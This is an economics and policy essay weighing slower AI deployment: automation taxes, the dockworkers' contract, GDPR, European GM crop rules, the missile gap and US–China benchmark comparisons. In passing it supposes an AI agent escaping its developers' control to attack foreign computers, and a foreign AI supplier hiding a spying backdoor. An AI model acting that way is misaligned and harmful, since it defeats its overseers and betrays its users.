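One of economists' two main arguments for deliberately slowing automation is that displaced workers can't borrow enough to get through the transition. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) model an economy in which workers lose income when firms automate their occupation, and recover part of it as they slowly move into other work. A person with savings might accept losing $5,000 now in return for $8,000 in ten years, since at 4% interest the later sum is worth about $5,400 today. A displaced clerk who is behind on her rent and can't get a loan would not. Firms use the market interest rate to decide how much to automate, so their decisions don't account for workers who can't wait for the later income.

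In Beraja and Zorzi's model, a government that cannot give displaced workers enough cash should tax automation temporarily, even if it doesn't care about inequality. They calibrated the model to the US using wages by occupation since 1980. The best tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway to its final level, instead of 16. Workers whose jobs are automated gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Social welfare rises by 0.20%. An earlier draft of the paper put that gain at 4%, 20 times as much, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction.

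The model covers established workers whose earnings fall, such as a 45-year-old bookkeeper, but the clearest losses in the payroll data are among people who were never hired, such as new graduates. The model's tax also makes new generations slightly worse off. On the other hand, the model's 16-year pace is based on older automation. If AI displaces people much faster than they can change occupation, more of them will run out of savings at once, which should strengthen the case for delay.

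The second argument is about inequality. If a government could directly compensate everyone who loses out to automation, it would have no reason to tax robots. But income taxes don't vary by occupation, so they can't favour people whose work robots do. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) shows that a tax on robots can help by keeping low wages from falling as far. The best rate depends on how much robots change wages at different income levels. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) gives the paper's published estimate as 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. The range in the paper's earlier draft was 3.78% to 6.42%. A tax in either range would slow automation only a little, and the best rate may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then affects wages less.

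The equality argument for taxing robots might not apply to AI. Industrial robots hurt lower-paid workers most, but if AI mainly replaced well-paid professionals, it could narrow the wage gap, and taxing it to reduce inequality would make no sense. McKinsey expects the opposite, with more than 70% of the decline in employment falling in the bottom two fifths of the wage distribution. A newer argument applies whoever is displaced. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes work by Falk and Tsoukalas, who reason that laid-off workers spend less, which hurts other businesses, and that firms ignore this loss when they automate.

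South Korea provides a partial test. In 2018 it cut its tax credit for automation from 7% to 3% for large firms, according to ITIF (2026), a think tank that opposes robot taxes. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) found that automation investment then fell sharply in industries with many affected firms, and that affected firms hired more workers. Those short of money invested less overall, while the others shifted investment to more productive uses, which suggests that the credit had encouraged them to buy too many robots. Removing a subsidy is gentler than adding a tax, however. The study also measured investment and employment rather than exports, so Korean exporters could still have lost some ground.

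### When production can move abroad

Most models of robot taxes leave out competition between governments. *Tax Competition for Automation Capital* (Kato and Loebbing, 2023) models governments that care more about workers' incomes than investors', and compares two cases with the same technology. In the model, if capital can't leave the country, better automation technology makes it more profitable. The government can then tax the extra profit and lower its taxes on labour, and workers end up with higher wages. If capital can move, each government leaves its taxes unchanged for fear of losing capital to the other, and wages fall as automation improves.

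AI makes this problem worse because little of it has to be located in the country that uses it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) considers a country whose firms license AI from a foreign multinational. A robot tax covers the machines in the country's factories but not the AI profits, which the multinational books abroad. A levy on AI revenue or a tax on the licence fee does reach those profits. This is less of a risk for the US than for most countries because many of the leading AI companies are American.

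A rule that slows the use of AI can also push work abroad if the work can be done there. If American call centres had to keep their human staff, clients could switch to automated centres in other countries. By contrast, patients would pay more if American hospitals had to keep their staff, but few would go abroad for treatment. The competition argument against such rules therefore has some force in industries that sell across borders, but much less in those that serve people where they live.

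### The dockworkers' contract

Ports lie between these extremes, and American dockworkers have won the best-known limits on automation. The 2018 contract of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, banned fully automated terminals and equipment and allowed partial automation only with protections for workers (S&P Global, 2023). The union struck for three days in October 2024 and reached a tentative agreement on automation the following January. Almost 99% of members who voted approved the new contract, according to gCaptain. The contract covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports and raises their pay by 62% over six years, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

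The *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) from the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), keeps the 2018 terms in force until September 2030 except where the two sides changed them. The main reported change requires employers to add one job for each semi-automated crane, including those already in place (Labor Notes, *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*). In New Jersey, the new workers will maintain the cranes rather than operate them.

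The union's president claimed "full protections against automation", The Maritime Executive reported, but the contract lets semi-automation expand. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116. At one extra job per crane, that would add 152 jobs, but Labor Notes points out that the port would still need fewer people than if it had no such cranes. The rule works more like a tax on each machine than a ban, because an employer will still install a crane if it saves more than the extra worker's wages.

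The evidence on productivity comes mostly from interested parties. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume after installing modern cranes. USMX says hours worked rose by the same proportion, and offers this as evidence that the cranes created jobs. If so, each hour of work moved about as many containers as before. The benefit was greater capacity, which matters a great deal to a port with no room to grow. One terminal's experience can't show what full automation would have added, or how much of the increase came from growing trade.

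The West Coast dockworkers' contract, by contrast, forbids the union from interfering with labour-saving devices and provides for robotic equipment, according to a fact sheet from the employers' group PMA (2025). Comparing the two coasts would be a natural way to measure the cost of the East Coast limits, though the ports also differ in size, cargo and rail links.

The limits on port automation can survive partly because ports have few competitors. Goods for a shop in New York can't be unloaded in Rotterdam, although some importers could use a West Coast or Canadian port. The cost of slower automation therefore falls mainly on American importers, exporters and consumers. It could make the country's exports slightly more expensive, but foreign ports could not take over most of the docks' work. Software companies and call centres can lose business to foreign competitors more easily. Their workers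 also lack the bargaining power of the 24,000 dockworkers, who can stop a large part of the country's trade by going on strike.

### Slower deployment or help for workers

Governments could instead leave the pace of AI deployment alone and help the workers it displaces. Wage insurance, for example, temporarily pays workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average automated worker to help her as much as their tax on automation. They consider this expensive because it would cost far more than Trade Adjustment Assistance, the existing American programme for workers who lose jobs to imports. But for McKinsey's 11 million workers, it would cost $220 billion, or $22 billion a year for a decade, which is less than 0.1% of US output. This figure is rough because the two studies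 define displaced workers differently and it leaves out the economic costs of higher taxes.

At that price, wage insurance seems better than a slowdown for established workers in industries that face foreign competition. It leaves firms free to automate, so they don't lose business to rivals. But somebody must decide who qualifies, and Goldman had to guess which workers AI had displaced. Slower deployment protects people without anyone having to identify them. Wage insurance also doesn't help graduates who can't find a first job, because they have no old wage to insure.

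Retraining could reach both groups, but Beraja and Zorzi cite research showing mixed results from government programmes that help people into new work. Many displaced workers would also need a long course to earn the credentials that growing occupations require, and some income while they took it. A slowdown would provide only time, which could make retraining more useful but would do little good if nobody used the extra years to train.

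Redistribution through taxes and cash payments helps people whether or not AI caused their troubles, but Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, thinks full employment should take priority. Irwin and Brown report that he would spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services. Workers could then choose between employers, which would give them more power over pay and conditions than cash payments would.

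The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to cause net job losses of less than 2% to 4% over five years. He would rather change what companies build, because he thinks they invest too much in replacing workers and too little in tools that help them. The payroll study partly supports this view, since young workers fared worse mainly where people used AI to do tasks for them. A policy that favoured helpful tools could protect jobs without slowing AI overall, but regulators would struggle to distinguish them from tools that replace workers, because the same model can draft a report for an analyst or do the analyst's whole job.

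In the survey by Karger and colleagues, most economists supported only retraining, while the public also wanted a universal basic income and a job guarantee. The survey measured support for each policy separately, so it doesn't show whether either group would choose any of these policies over slower deployment.

In the OECD survey, 16% of workers were extremely or very worried about losing their own jobs to AI within a year, and another 40% were somewhat concerned. Pew found that a larger share of American adults, 56%, were highly concerned about job loss from AI in general. The two surveys covered different people and periods, but they suggest that many people want workers protected but don't expect to need protection soon themselves. That could make them willing to support retraining or a job guarantee but less willing to pay higher prices for a slowdown.

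## Studies of earlier technologies and regulation

American dockworkers can slow automation without losing much trade to foreign ports, but most industries have no such protection. Economists have measured what happened to some of those industries when a government imposed new rules. Many of these studies show only whether a rule had a cost, which is not enough to support the competition argument, because a country loses ground only if its rivals escape the cost or profit from it.

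### European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data, and lets regulators fine them up to €20 million or 4% of yearly revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, which suggests developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32%.

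The law probably wasn't the main reason that old apps disappeared. In a reply to the study, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) point out that Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, which it had never done on that scale. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day in March 2018, well before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop.

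The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because it was about as large in Apple's store. But it began in 2017, before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, but a maturing market could have produced a similar fall. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law clearly had some effect, but it is not known how much of the 47% fall it caused.

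Even if the GDPR caused the whole decline in apps, Europe did not necessarily lose ground to the United States. The law covers anyone who handles the data of EU residents, so an American developer with European users had the same duties as a German one. This is also why Janßen and colleagues could find few unaffected apps for comparison.

Investment is a better measure of whether a region has fallen behind, because researchers can compare it across regions. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the monthly number of European deals fell by 26.1% relative to the US. The fall was about 31% for ventures that rely heavily on data and 34%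 for early-stage deals.

A relative fall can overstate how many deals Europe lost. If Europe and America each start with 100 deals a month and 15 move from Europe to America, Europe then has 85 and America 115. That is a gap of 26%, although Europe has lost only 15% of its deals. However, Jia, Jin and Wagman found similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world excluding the US, so a shift to America is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For the competition argument, such a shift would still be the worst outcome, because Europe's lost deals would go to a rival.

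A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), looked at where the money came from. It compared data-dependent industries with others in both Europe and the US, which removes general changes in European investment unrelated to privacy. In the data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms. American investors also led fewer rounds, so European start-ups may have lost their advice as well as their money.

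This is the best evidence here that a domestic rule can weaken a region's competitive position in a digital industry. But it covers less than the first year of the law, and the effect was largest in the first six months. It also concerns small, young companies, whereas a few very large ones build frontier AI.

The effect of an AI law on competition would also depend on which companies it covers. If the US required safety tests for every model sold to Americans, Chinese companies selling to Americans would have to pass them too, but a limit on training inside the US would bind only the companies that train there. The competition argument is therefore stronger against limits on training than against conditions for sale. Still, the investment data suggest that even conditions for sale can hurt domestic companies, probably because young firms sell mostly to customers nearby.

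### The 50-employee threshold in France

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that size. Since those firms might differ from others in ways unrelated to the regulation, the paper also examines how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports rose. Firms usually innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow past it.

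The researchers estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. That lowers yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%, which would leave the economy about 2% smaller after 20 years than it would otherwise be. The rules discourage only minor improvements, because a firm that is going to cross the threshold wants an invention big enough to make crossing worthwhile.

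Amodei's June plan for testing AI models also has a threshold, based on computing power. The French results suggest that exempting smaller models could discourage growth, because a company might keep its next model just under the limit. A leading company can't do that without falling behind the frontier, and the equivalent of a 2.6% tax on profits would hardly deter it when it expects to win an enormous market. A threshold might therefore reduce the US lead in models only slightly, while making it harder for other companies to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

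### The Porter hypothesis

Rules can also make firms more innovative. In 1991 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued that strict environmental rules often make firms more competitive, because pollution is usually wasted material and rules make managers look for the waste. Critics replied that a firm seeking profit would already have cut any waste worth cutting. But managers may put off investments that take time to pay off, and firms may spend too little on research that competitors can copy.

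Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, distinguish three versions of the hypothesis:

- Weak: well-designed environmental rules lead firms to innovate, whether or not the firms benefit.
- Strong: the innovation often saves firms more than the rules cost, so they become more competitive.
- Narrow: flexible rules, which set a goal and let firms choose the method, produce more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology.

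The weak version has good support. In one study that Ambec and colleagues review, firms whose pollution-control costs rose by 1% spent 0.15% more on research. These firms did not obtain more patents overall, but several other studies found more patents for environmental technology. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (2024), which combined the results of 58 papers, also found that regulation increased green innovation. Some of this innovation may have replaced other research.

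Evidence for the strong version is mixed. A survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries found that innovation prompted by regulation improved their performance, but not by enough to cover the cost of the rules. Timing may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In 17 Quebec manufacturing sectors, stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, but gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for it. *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?* (Lu and Pless, 2025) found that a Chinese rule from the late 1990s raised the productivity of regulated firms by 5% in less polluting industries. Part of that gain came from other firms closing.

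The two broadest reviews suggest that environmental rules usually make little difference to competitiveness. In *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, Cohen and Tubb (2018) collected over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications and found that the most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely for regions and countries than for single firms or industries. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation can improve competitiveness. That interpretation seems generous, since most estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero. In *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, Dechezlepretre and Sato (2017) found short-run losses in trade, jobs and productivity, mainly in heavily polluting or energy-intensive industries. These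 losses were small compared with general trends in production, but the benefits of cleaner technology did not outweigh them for the regulated firms.

The weak version probably applies to AI. If a government blocked powerful models until their developers could show they were safe, the developers would have a strong reason to spend more on safety research. The strong version is less likely to hold for a limit on the pace of AI development. A steel mill under a pollution rule can sell as much steel as before while emitting less smoke, but a limit on pace restricts the product itself. The small losses found in these reviews are therefore better evidence about the effects of audits and tests than about those of a pause.

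The narrow version offers some guidance on how to write the rules. In 1990 the US stopped prescribing how power companies should cut their sulphur emissions and let them trade permits instead. The companies switched to low-sulphur coal, blended fuels and improved their filters, at a much lower cost than expected. Amodei's proposal to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety improvements is similarly flexible, because it lets the company choose how to make its model safer. His proposed 60-to-90-day wait is inflexible, because even a company that made its model safe in a week would have to wait the full period.

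The harm from AI is also less local than the harm from many pollutants. If a city cleans up its refineries, its own residents breathe the cleaner air. But an AI agent that escapes its developers' control can attack computers in any country, so a country that restrained only its own companies would still be exposed to mistakes made elsewhere. Other countries would also share the benefit of its rules without bearing any of the burden.

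### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe has held back genetically modified (GM) crops for more than two decades, making this one of the longest tests of restricting a technology at home. The EU in effect stopped approving new GM crops in 1999 and later resumed approvals under strict rules. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, counts three GM plants that the EU has ever approved for cultivation. In 2018 European farmers grew one of them, an insect-resistant maize, on about 121,000 hectares in Spain and Portugal. Farmers worldwide grew GM crops on 191.7 million hectares that year.

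Research declined along with cultivation. A developer must notify a national authority before testing a GM plant in a field, and Ichim counted 1,687 notifications from 1991 to 2001 but only 868 from 2002 to 2018. By the end of that period there were about ten a year. Researchers who surveyed companies and institutes for the European Commission had expected trials to surge once the EU had new laws on labelling and tracing, according to Times Higher Education's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* (2003).

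In the same survey, the unclear legal situation was the main reason for the decline. About 22% of respondents cited it as their main reason for cancelling projects, while others blamed low public acceptance or an uncertain market. If uncertainty caused much of the damage, a restraint with a known end date should do less harm than an open-ended one. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data-centre moratorium is open-ended like the European freeze, since it would last until Congress passed several difficult laws.

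Some companies moved operations out of Europe. In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would stop developing GM crops for Europe and move the headquarters of its plant-biotechnology business to North Carolina. It blamed resistance from consumers and politicians, and expected to cut 140 jobs in Europe, according to Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations*. But in its statement, which GMWatch (2012) reposted, BASF also promised to strengthen research in Ghent and Berlin.

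The measured trade losses from Europe's restrictions on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) fell on other countries. The US, Canada and Argentina challenged the restrictions at the World Trade Organization in 2003 and won in 2006. *Trade Impact of European Measures on GMOs Condemned by the WTO Panel* (Disdier and Fontagné, 2009) estimated that the restrictions reduced US exports to Europe by $1.97 billion a year in 2003–2005, and Canadian exports by $350 million. These figures leave out sales that the exporters shifted to other markets, which research on Canadian oilseed rape and American maize found to be considerable.

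Argentina lost only $52 million a year, largely because it had let its farmers grow only the GM crops that its main customers had already approved. A large market can thus get countries that want to sell to it to adopt its limits. The US might have similar influence over foreign AI companies, but it would have hardly any over a Chinese military laboratory that sells nothing to Americans.

European farmers also lost the chance to use crops that foreign competitors could grow. *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing* points out that the EU imports GM crops that its own farmers may not plant, for use in food and animal feed. A country that slowed AI development while its firms used foreign models would be in much the same position, except that a foreign AI supplier might cut off access or build in a backdoor for spying.

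Strict rules did not make Europeans trust GM food. The share who supported its development fell from 50% in 1996 to 26% in 2010, although the EU gained members in that time. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* explains that the EU adopted strict rules partly because consumers were already sceptical, after several food scares and lobbying by environmental groups. The rules therefore can't have caused all of the distrust. But they required labels meant to give shoppers a choice, and shops in most EU countries ended up with almost no labelled products, so few people had the chance to get used to GM food.

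Ichim argues that Europeans have become more favourable to GM food, because 66% were worried about GM ingredients in 2010 and only 27% in 2019. But the surveys probably worded their questions differently, since GM ingredients barely moved in the ranking of people's worries, from sixth of 17 to eighth of 15. The GM case offers little support for the hope that safety rules will make people trust AI and use it more.

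New EU rules will treat some gene-edited plants like conventional ones, partly to make Europe more competitive. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made by gene editing, a newer and more precise method, had to go through the same approvals as GM crops. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026), the Council of the EU adopted the new rules in April 2026 to help European producers compete and to reduce dependence on other countries. Parliament approved them in June. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* says they will apply two years after they enter into force, by which time gene-edited crops will have been under the old rules for about ten years since the ruling.

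GM crops are the strongest evidence in this section that restraint can make a region lose its place in a technology. Europe was once at the forefront of the research, and its field trials have not recovered. But the loss was confined to one part of one industry. GM crops also have no obvious military use, and a farmer who adopts them ten years late can buy better seeds than the early adopters did. If AI improves itself quickly, a ten-year delay would do far more harm. American proposals would slow AI for months or a few years, however, so Europe's experience is mainly evidence against restraints that nobody can lift.

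### Ding's diffusion thesis

None of these cases shows whether a country's overall power depends more on inventing a technology or on using it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, across many industries. The usual account is that they rise by inventing first and dominating a few fast-growing industries. Spreading a technology takes decades because firms must reorganise and workers must learn new skills, so Ding considers a large supply of ordinary engineers more important than a few brilliant scientists.

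In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, and European science was ahead of American science. But American manufacturers were quicker to adopt machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and the US became the leading economic power. A century later, Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it dominated consumer electronics and memory chips. Japan never did, and Ding attributes this to American businesses' wider use of computers. Similarly, Germany made better use of the tank, a British invention, than Britain did.

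Three industrial revolutions are a small sample. In the first, Britain led in both inventing and adopting machinery, so its rise fits both accounts. The US had a larger population and more natural resources than its rivals, which could explain much of its rise. Still, the German and Japanese cases show that a country can lead in prominent new industries without becoming the strongest economy.

If Ding is right, slowing the use of AI is more dangerous to a country's position than slowing frontier development. A six-month pause in training delays a decades-long process by six months, but a policy that slows adoption can delay it by years. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, for example, the best tax on automation delays its halfway point by six years. Yet in much of the American debate, opponents of a slowdown talk mainly about who has the best model. Ding's argument also implies that slowing AI to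 protect jobs may sacrifice more national power than slowing it for safety. People who want to protect jobs could reply that some of that power is worth giving up, or that a country can limit AI in a few occupations while spreading it quickly through the rest of the economy.

Ding's thesis is less reassuring if AI departs from the historical pattern. AI agents might help firms reorganise, which electricity could not do. That would shorten the process from decades to years and make each lost month matter more. Some military uses, such as cyberattacks, don't depend on the wider economy. Recursive self-improvement could also put the leading country so far ahead that its rival's wider use of older models would matter little.

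### The missile gap

A country can also race because it is wrong about its rival. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. The US Air Force, which stood to get more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about his rockets, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Spy-plane photographs showed President Dwight Eisenhower no sign of a large build-up, but they covered only part of the Soviet Union and he kept them secret.

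Satellites soon provided better pictures, and in September 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, fewer than the Americans had. Yet the US went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false belief that the US was behind helped to create a real threat. The Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the US.

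Some of the same conditions exist in AI. Far more Americans think China is ahead in AI than think the US is, and some of the companies that warn about China profit from the belief that the country must hurry. A mistaken race in AI could also be dangerous in a way that the missile race was not, because hastily built AI might cause an accident without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon. However, outsiders can test the models that Chinese companies release, which they could not do with Soviet missiles in 1960.

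The United States overestimated Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, but this does not show that fears about rivals are usually exaggerated. In September 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, although the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. Physical evidence corrected both mistakes when American aircraft picked up fallout from the bomb and satellites photographed the missile sites. Photographs of data centres could not correct a mistake about a rival's AI models in the same way.

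## Measurements of the US–China gap and China's own restraints

Governments and researchers measure the gap between American and Chinese AI by testing the models. In these tests, the best American models were ahead of the best Chinese ones in late 2026, probably by six to nine months. The American advantage in chips and money is much larger. There is almost no reliable evidence on which country uses AI more.

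### Months between comparable models

Evaluators usually measure the gap as a time lag. They find an older American model that performs about as well as the best Chinese one and count the months between the two release dates.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. CAISI (2026) used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) to estimate each model's capability and each task's difficulty. It assumed that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when the two are equal, and chose the values that best fitted the results. DeepSeek's model scored level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. It received 800 points, against 1,260 for OpenAI's newest model.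 Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so the OpenAI model's odds were about 12 times as high.

Other evaluators have used different tests. Two studies examined only hacking skills: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI has also compared the two countries' models since 2023 on its general capability index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used the same index to compare open-weight and closed models rather than countries, though most of the best open models are Chinese. The Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports estimates by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and the Council on Foreign Relations'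 *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, April 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | The same model, by its developer's account | 3–6 months |
| Tveit Ihle | Chinese models up to early June 2026 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
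| Edwards and Emberson | Best open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese models on hacking, summer 2026 | 4–7 months (6–10 in 2025) |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, on hacking | 6–7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, its model seemed only two months behind. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, and Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese labs may be unintentionally training their models to do well on them. Easy tests also hide differences between models. On one mathematics competition in CAISI's set, DeepSeek's model scored 96% and OpenAI's 99%, but on a private test of translating software between programming languages, the scores were 44% and 78%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns for a similar reason against judging every generation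 of models by one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the period when it was written. The private tests are therefore the better guide, and they show longer lags.

Percentages are even more misleading. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the underlying scores as 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Arena's scale has an arbitrary zero, so adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a narrow lead, but voters mostly judge everyday answers,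 which would hardly reveal a model's advantage on a day-long programming task. Two other articles give percentages that cannot be converted into months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3% in October, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) takes its 6% figure, for June, from Bloomberg Intelligence.

The apparent lead also depends on who released a model last. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described this as a possible collapse of the American lead, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By mid-September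 it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A joint British and American evaluation, which AISI summarises, found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking.

In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In June the leading American model was only about 17% ahead, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. The American lead has probably grown since the summer, though by less than the change in scores. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* puts China's lag at up to nine months.

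All these comparisons cover released models. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of 25 researchers expected companies to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. One reason they gave was that rivals can copy what a company releases. If American labs hold back more than Chinese ones, the American lead in development is longer than the tests indicate. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put Moonshot's model four to six months behind, a smaller gap than before, but added that "the months are denser now" because AI is advancing faster.

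### Computing power and money

Analysts count computing power in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two writers' separate estimates of China's total from April 2026. One added up the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made or rented abroad. The other worked backwards from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Both arrived at about 2.8 million, but they would be confident of that figure only to within a factor of ten. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a later estimate of 4.6 million from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which expects 8.8 million in 2027. The later estimate may be higher more because of its method than because China's computing power grew.

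The American share is easier to establish because most of the chips are American designs. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10%. In the first half of 2026, the American share was 78%. China got 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the world average. For training alone, the Institute for Progress puts the American advantage at about 16 to 1.

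The gap in spending is similarly large. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American cloud companies would invest roughly $764 billion in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for China's biggest technology firms. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. That 23-fold difference overstates the American advantage because it leaves out Chinese state funds, as the AI Index itself cautions.

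Electricity is the exception. According to *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026), China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the US in 2025, and American data centres could be 49 gigawatts short by 2028. The US may therefore soon have more chips than it can power. China has spare power but can't get enough chips to use it. A long halt to building American data centres would therefore erode the US's most secure advantage.

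### Use by firms and people

Most available usage figures measure whose models people choose. Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that in early July the Chinese model GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models. But the US government had only just lifted its ban on Anthropic's two strongest models, and OpenRouter's customers care more about price than most developers do. American banks and security firms still largely avoid Chinese models because they worry about their data.

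The popularity of Chinese models also does not mean that China uses AI more. An American firm that downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on American servers adds to AI use in the American economy. This kind of use is now large. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled in late March. China earns little from such use, though it may gain influence over technical standards.

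China installs more industrial robots than any other country, which suggests that its factories adopt new machinery quickly, but many of those robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries rise by spreading technologies, the gap in AI use matters most, yet analysts measure it worse than any other gap. A proper comparison would require the same survey of firms in both countries, asking which tasks they give to AI and how often.

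### How American advances reach China

The Institute for Progress calculates that an American advantage of 16 to 1 in training would produce a lead of about 13 months if Chinese labs worked entirely by themselves. It puts the actual lead at about 6.5 months and attributes the difference to distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, The Korea Times reports. China rejects the accusation.

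The estimate is made by subtraction, so it would also count as distillation anything else that helps Chinese labs do more with fewer chips. Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese firms as deliberately leaner and more efficient. Good results on public tests would also shrink the measured gap. Distillation therefore probably contributes half at most.

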